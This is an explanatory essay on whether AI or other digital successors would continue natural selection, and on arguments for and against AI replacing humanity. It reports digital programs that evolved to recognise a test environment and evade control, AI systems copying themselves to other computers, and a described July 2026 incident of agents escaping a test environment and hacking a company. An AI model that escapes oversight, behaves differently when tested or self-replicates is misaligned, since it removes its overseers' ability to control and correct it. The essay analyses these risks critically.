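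1. A firm stores its routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions in an AI system.
2. Someone copies the system to a new place.
3. The copy recruits people and trains them, and the result is a firm much like the first.
4. Competition favours the firms whose systems most reliably produce others like themselves.

Franchises already come close to copying a firm. A new branch of a hamburger chain gets recipes, a manual and a training scheme from head office, and hires its own staff. An AI system could carry over much more of how a firm works, including things nobody has written down.

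These firms would be new evolving units, but people would have a different place in them than in the inherited pair. A daughter firm would inherit its AI system but hire its people, much as any microbes that can carry out the next step of the nitrogen cycle can fill that role. An employee's children would have no special connection with the firm. Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the system.

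### Who would be the mitochondrion?

The partner that starts a transition doesn't necessarily end up in control. Once selection acts on a human-AI pair, control could go to whichever partner is best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information. Rainey warns that AI's origin as a human creation "would confer no protection". Humans could become essential but subordinate, as mitochondria are in cells.

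Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg suggested a division of labour in a 2025 paper. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), humans could provide reproduction and energy, while AI served as the hub for information. This resembles the relationship between a mitochondrion and a nucleus, except that humans would handle reproduction. Each new human-AI pair would require a human birth, so humans start with control of the step that matters most to selection. To fill the role of the nucleus, AI would have to take over decisions about having children. The institute says AI already influences people's choice of partners, which makes such a takeover conceivable, but influencing whom people meet is much weaker than controlling whether they become parents.

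A human-AI pair could also be a unit of selection without having a single mind, even if its members often disagreed, provided that it left similar pairs behind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, treats the two as separate questions and asks what else a pair would need to be one cognitive individual.

### From market competition to evolvable AI

AI might also evolve without any human partner. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition among developers already meets Lewontin's conditions, because AI systems vary, developers base new ones on old ones, and the more successful ones spread. He expected that companies and armed forces would beat more cautious rivals by giving their systems more independence, and that selection would therefore come to favour selfish systems.

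The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich disagreed with Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* (2024). They accepted that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but thought it a poor example because people with foresight direct it. They compared it to domestication. Breeders made dogs friendlier than wolves by not letting aggressive animals reproduce, and AI developers likewise keep systems that are helpful and obedient. *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, published by Human Progress, defines domestication by whether people control an animal's reproduction, so house cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich did agree with Hendrycks that advanced AI systems could be a grave danger if they went feral, reproducing without human supervision.

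In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in the journal *PNAS* that this could happen fairly soon. (Szathmáry wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution* with John Maynard Smith.) In the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they used the term "evolvable AI" for systems whose "components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". They distinguished a breeder setting, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem setting, in which nobody does and whatever spreads best becomes common.

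The paper's worry about evolvable AI doesn't depend on AI becoming cleverer than people. The rabies virus has no intelligence but manipulates the behaviour of the mammals it infects, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* points out. The paper also doesn't claim that the transition has already happened. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, it treats two thresholds as still uncrossed, because people maintain the systems and developers' deployment policies limit open-ended evolution.

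### Programs that learned to cheat

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry looked to digital evolution for evidence of what happens in an ecosystem setting. In digital evolution, researchers let small computer programs copy themselves with occasional errors. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* argues that this is real evolution, not a simulation of it. The programs do vary, and some leave more copies than others.

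The ecologist Tom Ray built the best-known system, Tierra, more than thirty years ago. Its programs competed for memory and processing time, and Ray didn't set them a goal. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes what followed. Shorter programs appeared and copied themselves faster. Parasites then evolved that had lost the instructions for copying and used those of their neighbours. Some hosts became immune, and other programs began to exploit the parasites. Cooperating programs also evolved, and cheats then invaded them.

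In another system, Avida, each program has its own protected memory, and researchers reward programs for solving logic problems. Rainey's essay recounts how Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, tried to stop faster-copying mutants from taking over. He moved each new mutant to a separate test environment and eliminated it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This worked until some mutants evolved to pause their growth in response to the test environment. They passed the test, returned to the main population and took over. Ofria then varied the test environment at random so that programs couldn't recognise it, but they evolved a way around that too.

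Ofria removed the fast mutants that his test could detect, which left the ones it couldn't. The programs had no intent to deceive anybody. Müller and his co-authors conclude from cases like this, and from antibiotics and pesticides, that any imperfect control over reproduction selects for whatever escapes it.

All of these programs could already copy themselves, though, and that may not be enough for evolution. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, searched 3 billion random Avida programs and found 170 that could copy themselves, or about one in 18 million. They concluded that such programs are likely, but not certain, to be able to evolve. Their counterexample is the ordinary computer virus, which copies itself very well without evolving. The study used tiny programs in a system built for evolution, so it is weak evidence about the odds for a large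 AI model.

### Are developers still the breeders?

Boudry answered in a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, which *PNAS* published in July 2026. His fuller essay in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* accepts the difference between the two settings but denies that AI is close to leaving the first.

One disagreement is about whether selecting AI systems for intelligence makes them harder to control. Farmers have bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, neither of which helps the animal escape. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might help them escape. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control, but this is weak evidence because a chess program can only choose chess moves. His argument that ability doesn't bring a wish to dominate is stronger, but Ofria's mutants evaded control without any such wish.

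Boudry also disagrees with Müller and his co-authors about what happens when many people do the selecting. Anyone can download and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and some users will prefer models that evade filters or attack computers. Müller's group thinks this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry compares it to dog breeding before central registries, when thousands of people bred dogs for their own purposes. He argues that if someone breeds a model to attack computers, the harm comes from that person's intentions and not from blind evolution. His argument seems correct for traits that somebody wants.

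It doesn't cover traits that people select for by accident. Farmers have pulled barnyard grass out of rice fields by hand for many centuries. In some places the weed now looks very like young rice, because farmers missed the plants they couldn't tell apart from the crop. People did all the selecting, but they made the weed harder to remove. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) makes a similar point about AI, that developers judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but disastrous failures.

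In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that this was true of all breeding until recently, including dog breeding, though he accepts that it carries some risk. He also denies that present systems deceive anyone in the biological sense. A harmless moth that mimics a dangerous one leaves more offspring because birds avoid it, but he says an AI model's future copies don't depend on whether it deceives people. This conflicts with his earlier essay, where he argued that laboratories retrain models that behave deceptively and so select against the trait. If developers remove the deception they catch, a model's future depends partly on whether they catch it. This is a milder form of the barnyard grass problem, because the grass spreads its own seed, while a model with a hidden fault gets copied only if people like it for some other reason.

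As evidence that the danger is close, Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves to other computers, though they accept that this ability didn't come from evolution. One of Boudry's readers mentioned a real incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. This was plainly a failure of control, so Boudry's description of AI's history so far as "total domestication" is too strong. But it would have been natural selection only if the escaped agents had left more successors than the others, and those successors had inherited whatever helped the agents escape.

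Boudry expects that if AI systems started to evolve in the wild, a long arms race would follow, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, although avian malaria in Hawaii was an exception. But feral AI would need humans only while people ran the power stations, and after that the comparison with parasites would be much less reassuring.

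### Who decides what gets copied?

Lewontin's conditions don't mention who does the selecting, so they hold for a good deal of AI development already.

| Setting | What varies | What later versions inherit | Who decides what gets copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models inside a company | Weights, training data and methods | Weights, data or methods from earlier models | Developers, partly by test scores |
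| Models that anyone can download | Modified and merged weights | Most of the original weights | Thousands of users, for their own reasons |
| Automated search for better agents | Prompts and code | Code from an earlier agent | A program, using tests that people chose |
| AI that copies itself in the wild | Anything that changes between copies | Anything the copy contains | Nobody |

Every row describes current practice except the last, which describes something that could happen. Selection needs variation, so it can act only between versions of a model, not among identical copies.

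Inheritance in AI is also broader than in deer, because developers can write what one model has learned into the weights of the next. They can also merge two models or copy code from an unrelated system, much as bacteria pick up genes from their neighbours. Müller and his co-authors expect this to make AI evolution faster than biological evolution.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system from 2025, belongs in the third row. It takes a coding agent from its archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the new agent on programming problems. Good agents stay in the archive and can become parents. Müller and his co-authors think such systems are moving gradually towards an ecosystem setting. Boudry disagrees because people chose the programming problems, and success on those problems largely determines which agents reproduce.

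People can help with selection, reproduction, or both, and *Real-World Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper, classifies evolving robots by each kind of help separately. Dogs can reproduce without our help, but breeders choose the pairs. Current AI models mostly depend on people for both. An online service that automatically made more copies of whichever agent earned the most money would still need people to supply the computers, but nobody would choose which agents to copy. In that respect, which matters most, the service would be an ecosystem, even though no AI had escaped. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable criteria to mark where a breeder setting ends, which regulators would need for cases like this.

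The laboratories' own figures suggest that AI does a growing share of the work of producing new AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities.

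These figures measure who does the work but don't show who decides what gets copied. An AI system that writes most of the code for the next model is producing variation. If it also chose which finished model to keep, it would be doing the selection too, and people could stop being the breeders even if every system obeyed them.

### Would design put an end to selection?

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, thinks design is replacing replication. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that people make intelligent beings by having children, but don't understand how their children's minds work. He expects us to understand the minds we design and so be able to change them deliberately. AI systems could then design further AI systems.

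Present AI doesn't fit this description very well. Developers design the training process, but the process produces the weights, and nobody fully understands how a large model works. Boudry, the optimist in the other dispute, concedes that engineers may be returning to older methods, choosing what performs well without knowing exactly why. In this respect, developing a language model is more like breeding dogs than designing a bridge.

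If Sutton is right about the future, though, and designers come to understand everything they build, design would replace random mutation as the source of new variants. Designs could still differ, later ones could still resemble earlier ones, and some could still spread more than others. Suppose 1,000 machines each design their own successors. Ten of them put extra effort into this and leave two successors each, while the other 990 leave one each. If successors inherit the tendency to put in extra effort, after seven generations 1,280 machines will have it and 990 won't.

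Designers could prevent this. If they find the tendency and remove it from a fraction *c* of the successors that would have had it, each machine with the tendency leaves 2(1 − *c*) successors that keep it. The tendency dies out if *c* is more than one half. So design can overcome selection without being perfect, but the designers have to notice the tendency and want to remove it. In this example, the designers are the machines, and those with the tendency might see nothing wrong with it.

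A designed successor would escape selection on its designs if one designer controlled them all, or if each one started from scratch. The second is hard to imagine, since designers usually keep what worked last time. Sutton may be right that copying will matter less, but variation, inheritance and selection can continue without exact copies, even if no file passes from one machine to the next. By Godfrey-Smith's test, we only need to know which machine came from which, so designers that made their successors resemble themselves would be parents.

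### The four successors under selection

| Successor | Could it evolve without people choosing? | Would there be a transition in individuality? |
|---|---|---|
| Brain emulations | Yes, if they control their own copying and compete | Yes, if groups of copies reproduce as wholes |
| AI systems trained on human writing | Yes, if they can copy themselves and their differences last | Not with humans, but perhaps among the systems |
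| Human and AI pairs | Yes, through the birth of children who inherit both partners | Yes, if the differences between pairs pass to the children |
| Machines with no human data | Yes, if they vary and build others like themselves | Not from building machines alone |

If emulations formed the groups Shulman describes, in which copies of one person accept deletion for the good of the group, the change would be a fraternal transition, like the origin of multicellular organisms. Machines built without human data would most resemble Tierra. People would have designed the first ones, and selection could act on any differences that arose later.

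Human breeding of AI systems would end if the systems outlived humanity. Without people, the domestic silk moth would soon die out, because it can't fly properly and depends on people to breed, whereas pigs readily go wild. AI systems that needed people to decide which of them to copy would die out like the moths. Others might already be able to copy and maintain themselves, and these would become feral. One of Boudry's readers pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails, because they descend from animals that people bred. Feral AI would likewise start out with the traits people had selected, but it would keep them only as long as they didn't interfere with its being copied.

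The human-AI pair is the only one of the four in which humans could become part of a new unit of selection. For that to happen, children would have to inherit both partners, along with the differences that made some combinations of human and AI do better than others. If every family had the same AI system, selection would still act on the humans, and the system would be part of their environment, like the climate.

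If the pairs did meet these conditions, they would continue both the human line and the process of selection, with the pair as a new unit. Selection likewise continued without a break when the archaeon and the bacterium merged, and both lines of descent carried on inside the combined cell. Even if organisms are the units of selection, a pair would continue the process, provided that an organism can have an artificial part. The human part might not stay much like us, though. The bacterium's descendants, mitochondria, have lasted for well over a billion years, but they have lost most of their genes and can't live outside the cell.

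## Does it matter whether a successor continues the process?

Even if a digital successor continued the process that produced us, we would still have to decide whether that was a reason to want one. Mitochondria, for example, have been very successful at surviving and reproducing, but few people would want their descendants to succeed in that way.

People often confuse the question of whether a successor would continue the process with the question of whether that matters. In October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) discusses this remark. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Many readers thought Musk meant that machines should replace people, though he didn't say so. But calling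 this outcome a success for humanity assumes that humanity's purpose is to start the next stage.

### The missing premise

Some people make the inference openly. A founder of the "effective accelerationist" movement, who writes as Beff Jezos, claims that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more energy, and that one of the movement's goals is to help this along. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, quotes the passage. If we put natural selection in place of energy, the full argument is:

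1. Natural selection produced humanity.
2. A certain digital successor would carry on natural selection after humans had gone.
3. So it would continue the process that produced humanity.
4. What that process preserves is worth preserving, and worth enough to make up for the loss of humanity.
5. So it would be acceptable for the successor to replace humanity.

People tend to leave out step 4, which nothing in biology supports. The transmissible tumour of dogs has preserved most of one dog's genome for thousands of years, and dogs would be better off without the tumour.

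We need some standard other than selection to judge whether its products are good, since it has produced tapeworms as well as eyes and friendship. Even a defender who says that selection has usually produced good things relies on such a standard. We can apply that standard directly to the successor, so the argument no longer depends on whether the successor continues the process.

The argument can also go wrong by changing the meaning of "continue". Machines with no human data could continue the same kind of process, selection, without being our descendants. The fact that people care about their descendants is a reason to value continuation by descent, so it doesn't support step 4 for those machines.

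People who oppose succession sometimes make the reverse inference, that because a successor wouldn't belong to the human line, something precious would be lost. This also needs a premise, that the end of a line is always a loss. Couples who adopt children and have none of their own end their lines of descent, and hardly anyone thinks this is a pity if the family is happy. The end of selection needn't be a loss either. Selection works because some individuals die early or fail to have offspring, so a world without it might be kinder.

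In practice, though, the end of the human line is better evidence of a loss than continued selection is of a gain. As far as we know, only members of the human line can write a letter or keep a promise, so if the line ended tomorrow, nobody would be left to do either. Inferring a loss from the end of the line is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb, though that may change if something else can do these things.

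### Selection could remove what we value

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom argued that evolution could continue while everything we care about disappeared. He thought the past trend from bacteria to people gave little assurance that the next steps would also be improvements. He described two ways evolution could go wrong, using the example of emulated minds that copy themselves and compete.

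One way is that consciousness disappears. An emulation that needs to do its accounts could buy time on a specialised arithmetic program instead of knowing arithmetic. It could later do the same for language, and then for planning. If specialists do each job more cheaply than a whole mind can, selection favours emulations that outsource more. Eventually, only specialised programs might be left, trading with each other. Their economy would be more complex than ours, but it might contain nobody whose welfare mattered. Bostrom argued that selection wouldn't preserve consciousness just because we value it, though he didn't claim to know that efficient programs would lack it.

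The other way is that minds stay conscious but stop doing anything enjoyable. People spend a lot of time on music, jokes, sport and parties. These may have evolved partly because they are hard to fake, so they advertise health or skill, much as a peacock's tail does. If emulations could inspect each other's code, they would have an easier way to tell who was worth working with, and those that still spent time on music would be at a disadvantage.

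Even a small disadvantage in copying can make emulations with hobbies rare, without anyone attacking them or disliking their hobbies. Suppose 99% of emulations have hobbies, which cause them to leave 5% fewer copies per round than emulations that only work. The two kinds are equally common after about 90 rounds, and the hobbyists make up less than 1% after 180.

Bostrom's argument only needs the bad outcome to be possible, so it still holds if consciousness does something that is hard to do in any other way. Perhaps consciousness does, since it has survived several hundred million years of competition among animals, if fish are conscious. If the bad outcome is possible, continuation in kind doesn't guarantee that anything of value continues, and step 4 fails as a general principle. Bostrom thought people might have to interfere with selection to keep what it had produced, and his remedy was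 a singleton, which could restrain the competitors that had given up everything except work.

### The case for stepping aside

The most careful defence of replacement, Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, does not rely on step 4. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build minds with any morally relevant trait they like, including consciousness, and to leave out human vices. He uses evolution mainly to explain what is wrong with us. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made life good, so we age, treat each other cruelly and want things we can't have.

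His argument then goes roughly like this:

1. It is wrong to gain a little for ourselves at a much greater cost to future generations. This holds even when our choice affects who will be born, so that no particular person ends up worse off than they would have been. (A climate policy changes who meets whom, and so which people exist in two hundred years.)
2. If no particular person is worse off, the wrong must lie in choosing a lower level of well-being over a higher one.
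3. The same reasoning favours choosing a higher level over a lower one when it costs us comparatively little.
4. Artificial creatures could have much better lives than humans and use fewer resources.
5. So once we can make such creatures, we should make them and let humanity die out.

Shiller rules out force and suicide, and he doesn't want to stop anyone from having children. Instead, each generation could be smaller than the last. If each were half the size, it would take about 23 generations, or nearly 600 years, for eight billion people to become fewer than a thousand, and those people would have the company of their artificial progeny. He leaves open whether we would be obliged to do this, but calls it the good and decent thing.

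Shiller answers several objections. If struggle and failure give life depth, we could build creatures with the right amount of both, and it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had it. Improving humans might be possible, but it is probably harder than designing new creatures, and humans would still need farmland. If humans add to the world's diversity, artificial creatures could add more. Shiller would also allow a few small human communities to remain for the sake of diversity, in which case our species wouldn't go extinct.

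The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that the creatures would be conscious. Shiller accepts that it is very reasonable to doubt whether we could ever know this. Suppose an artificial life is worth ten human lives if the creature is conscious and nothing if it isn't. Replacement then has the higher expected value if the probability of consciousness is above 10%. At 20%, its expected value is twice that of keeping humans, but there is an 80% chance that nothing of value would remain. Someone could sensibly refuse that bet, especially since little would be lost in comparison by waiting to learn more.

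Shiller also concedes that his argument can be read as a *reductio*, meaning that anyone sure the conclusion is false should reject one of the assumptions. He adds in a footnote that, for similar reasons, it is about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth. Many readers will take that as evidence that well-being isn't the only thing that matters.

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who hosts the podcast *The Trajectory*, has a different reason to welcome a successor. He defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and wise that we would gladly let it, and not humanity, determine the future of life. At his June 2025 symposium on the idea, which Kylie Robison described for *WIRED*, he said the successor should be conscious and should keep developing new abilities and kinds of experience. According to Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is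 your successor*, Faggella thinks we have a moral duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside.

The best argument for wanting the process to continue is that much of what makes human life good was unavailable to our ancestors. If a fish could have stopped evolution at fish, there would have been no music or mathematics, and there may be other goods as far beyond us as music is beyond a fish. This seems a good reason to hope that the process doesn't end with humans, but it gives us no reason to expect that the successor we happen to get will have those goods. Faggella's requirement that a successor be conscious is important here, because without it, something could keep developing new abilities and still be like the economy Bostrom describes, in which nobody is conscious, though even a conscious successor might suffer.

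Richard Sutton also puts consciousness ahead of biology. He told Jacobin, for *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), that biological extinction wasn't the point, because humanity's understanding and consciousness could go on without flesh. In a *Wall Street Journal* essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, David A. Price asked him whether he would be at peace with AI systems wiping us out. Sutton replied that there was nothing sacred about human DNA. He may be right about that, but most people who object to being killed have other reasons for objecting.

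### Reasons to keep humans

In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* (2022), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued that people who plan for the long run overlook the obvious goal of keeping humanity human. Most of what we value depends on having bodies, parents and a limited lifespan. Creatures that had engineered away grief might find much of our literature pointless, and it isn't clear that they would be better off, since we would be judging their lives by human tastes. It is hard to say what has to stay the same. A person from 100,000 years ago might regard us as hardly human, but we don't usually think that was a reason to stop changing.

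People who favour succession often compare this attachment to racism. The philosopher Bernard Williams answered a similar charge in *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us, and asked any human who agreed with them, "Which side are you on?" Williams thought that loyalty to other humans needs no further justification, just as a mother needs none for saving her own child first. Critics point out that a racist could ask the same question. Williams replied that racists usually feel they have to offer reasons, and that the reasons are false. His argument seems to give more support to the claim that people may refuse to be replaced than to the claim that replacing them would make the world worse.

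The philosopher G. A. Cohen held that we should keep an existing valuable thing even when we could exchange it for something slightly more valuable. On this view, a museum shouldn't burn a good painting to make room for a slightly better one. Johann Frick makes a related claim about people in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017). He thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake because of capacities such as language, moral reasoning and art, and that the right response to this value is to preserve it. Frick can therefore oppose extinction without holding that we should create as many people as possible.

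Brain emulations might have all of these capacities. If so, they would be valuable for the same reason, and Frick's view would give us a reason to preserve them too. But it wouldn't follow that they could take our place. Building a perfect copy of Venice wouldn't make it permissible to demolish the original. This objection to replacement is weaker if humanity will die out whatever we do, since a copy of Venice would then be much better than no Venice at all.

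In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler argues that much of the meaning in the lives of people alive now depends on a "collective afterlife", by which he means other people living after us. Danaher describes Scheffler's main thought experiment in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. You will live a long, normal life, but you know that a catastrophe will kill everyone else 30 days after your death. Nothing in your own experience has to change, but Scheffler thinks many of your projects would seem pointless to you, because a cure for cancer or a great novel needs people who will use it or read it after you are gone.

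Danaher changes "people" to "human-like beings" and argues that artificial offspring could provide this afterlife better than children can, because they would be less fragile. The offspring would have to see the world much as we do and share enough of our values. This argument works for the novelist but not for the cancer researcher, because Danaher wants the offspring to be free of human diseases, so they would have no use for the cure.

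His argument is also a better reason to add artificial offspring than to replace anyone. Suppose humans have an 80% chance of lasting for some long period, artificial offspring have a 60% chance, and these chances are independent. The chance that at least one lasts is then 92%, and replacing the humans would lower it to 60%. The chances may not be independent, though, since the artificial offspring could endanger humans.

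Scheffler's point is also a problem for Shiller's argument, which depends on the harm to present people being fairly small. If people's projects would lose their meaning once they knew that humanity was ending, the harm is large. How large depends on whether they would accept artificial readers, patients and grandchildren as substitutes, which only some people would.

### Does Parfit's argument work for a species?

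Several of these disputes are about whether it matters that the *same* humanity continues. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what matters in an individual person's survival.

Suppose surgeons transplant each half of a patient's brain into a different body, and two people wake up with her memories and character. They can't both be her, because they are two people and she was one, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. So, strictly speaking, she no longer exists. But if only one transplant had worked, she would have survived, and a second success can hardly make the outcome as bad as death. Parfit concluded that we should care about psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits, which a person can have with two later people at once. He also concluded that it doesn't matter what causes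 this continuity.

This part of the argument also applies quite well to species. Some biologists, following Willi Hennig, hold that a species ends whenever it splits in two. Suppose half of a deer population reaches an island and the two halves become separate species. By Hennig's rule, the old species is extinct. If the island deer had drowned on the way, the mainland deer would have continued as the old species. Nobody who cares about deer would think it better for half of them to have drowned. Likewise, if humanity split into two branches, whether *Homo sapiens* had survived might depend on a naming rule, and it would be odd to care very much about survival in that sense.

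Psychological continuity is harder to apply to a species, because a species has no memories or plans. The nearest equivalent is probably that later generations learn from earlier ones, remember them, and carry on some of what they were doing. Parfit distinguished direct connections from chains of them. We have few direct connections with farmers of 5,000 years ago, but an unbroken chain of people teaching children links us to them. On this measure, brain emulations would continue humanity very well. AI systems trained on human writing might have more direct connections with dead authors than most living people do, though far fewer with anyone who never wrote anything down. Machines with no human data would have almost no such connections.

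However, a species consists of people who have their own interest in surviving. An emulation might preserve what matters about the person whose brain was scanned, but a language model trained on everything people ever wrote wouldn't do this for any of them. So humanity as a whole could have a great deal of continuity with its successor even if nothing that matters about any individual was preserved. Parfit's argument therefore can't show that being replaced would be harmless to the people replaced. At most it suggests that if they all lived full lives first, as Shiller proposes, the end of the biological species might not be a further loss.

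Parfit thought human extinction would be terrible. He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because civilisation could otherwise have lasted for a very long time. A successor could provide that kind of future if its members had good lives, but not if it weren't conscious.

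### When would humanity count as extinct?

On some definitions, preventing human extinction is compatible with replacing every human being. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) distinguishes two ways our species could go extinct. It could turn into one or more new forms of life, which is close to what palaeontologists call pseudoextinction, or it could die out without any meaningful replacement or continuation. Bostrom's definition of existential risk, from other papers, covers the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and the permanent destruction of its potential for desirable development, but doesn't mention our species. If an AI system killed everyone and went on thinking, intelligent life from Earth wouldn't be extinct. Bostrom could still call this an existential catastrophe, but only if the AI system's future were much less desirable than ours might have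 been.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and counts any new kinds of moral agent we give rise to as part of humanity. In *The End Is Only the Beginning*, published in The American Scholar, a critic questions the word "us" in Ord's promise that trillions of years lie ahead of us, arguing that creatures who need food, water and oxygen can't reach other galaxies.

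Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the idea of human extinction, uses separate terms for these outcomes. Terminal extinction means our species disappears forever. Final extinction means it also leaves no successors. Normative extinction means there are successors, but they lack something important, such as consciousness. The table applies some of these definitions to the four imagined successors, assuming that no other humans are left.

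| Successor | Terminal extinction? | Final extinction? | Does humanity continue, in Ord's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulations | Yes | No | Yes, if they are moral agents |
| AI systems trained on human writing | Yes | No | Only if they are moral agents |
| Human and AI pairs | No, unless they become a new species | No | Yes |
| Machines with no human data | Yes | No, if things we designed count as successors | Only if they are moral agents |

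Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the popular term for the view that AI should inherit the world covers only people who want AI systems to replace us. Many others in Silicon Valley want to become something else, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist because posthumans would take the place of our biological species. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* similarly argues that uploaded people would be so unlike us that we would class them as a new species. It quotes a 2017 blog post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants.

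Torres is right that a promise to save "humanity" may not cover *Homo sapiens*. But a single label for both groups hides a difference that most people would care about. One group hopes to upload their own minds without getting rid of anyone else, while the other would accept AI systems killing everyone. It matters a great deal whether the people who disappear have agreed to it, and none of these definitions takes that into account.

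They also don't capture everything that people fear. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a conversation with someone at a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule over us permanently and thought this much better than everyone dying. In that future, our species survives and people go on having children. Teslo objects that people would no longer decide their own future. Ord's definition could include this as lost potential, but a count of surviving humans wouldn't reflect it.

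### Why the idea of succession spreads

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, tried in October 2025 to explain why pro-succession ideas catch on, whether or not they are true. His explanation is itself evolutionary. Ideas vary, people pass them on, and some spread because they relieve an uncomfortable tension between things people already believe.

Kulveit thinks the many tensions around AI are easier to bear if we see replacement by AI as a noble next step. Many of the people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous but also want to think of themselves as good, and in this view they are heroes. It is sad to imagine becoming obsolete and frightening to imagine everybody dying. Most of us have also learned to associate technology with progress, and nobody likes to be on the losing side.

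He expects such ideologies to form mostly from existing ideas. Some make humanity seem less worth saving, for example by calling us cruel apes. Others present AI systems as our children, as Moravec did, or succession as inevitable. AI systems may also help spread these ideas, because a chatbot character that convinces people it is conscious may get them to protect it and pass it on. AI companies counteract this by training their systems to seem harmless and, often, to deny being conscious.

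None of this shows that succession would be bad, and Kulveit doesn't claim that it does. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while daydreaming of a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because of the evidence for it. We can likewise check the premises of Shiller's argument, whatever led him to write it. But the origin of a belief does affect how much weight we should give to its popularity. If AI engineers would find succession appealing whether or not it was a good idea, the support of some of them is very weak evidence that it is.

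The opposite belief can be explained in the same way. We would expect selection to produce creatures that dread their own replacement, and Shiller regards our attachment to our species as a bias like attachment to our own sex or race. If this kind of explanation were enough to refute a belief, it would refute both.

Kulveit does think succession is a false and dangerous ideal, and gives his reasons in an appendix. People could become much wiser, individually and together, so any decision to hand over the world should wait until they have. A handover might be irreversible, and we don't understand consciousness well enough to know what we would destroy. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so a handover would probably require force or deception. He also accuses some advocates of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, and then acting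 as though this justified whatever succession is likely if nobody intervenes. This last criticism seems the strongest, because if Bostrom is right, an unplanned succession is the kind most likely to lose what made the idea attractive.

To explain why people hold the belief, Kulveit's essay offers a mechanism and some well-chosen quotations, but no measurements. The journalist Jasmine Sun interviewed AI workers off the record and, according to Qureshi, found a few who hope that machines will run the world. That fits Kulveit's account, but it doesn't show how common the view is among AI workers or whether it is rarer elsewhere. Kulveit predicts that the tension will be strongest among people who work closest to advanced AI, and that it will grow as the technology improves. Researchers could test this by asking AI engineers, other engineers and the general public the same questions over several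 years. If succession turned out to be just as popular among people outside AI, he would need another explanation.
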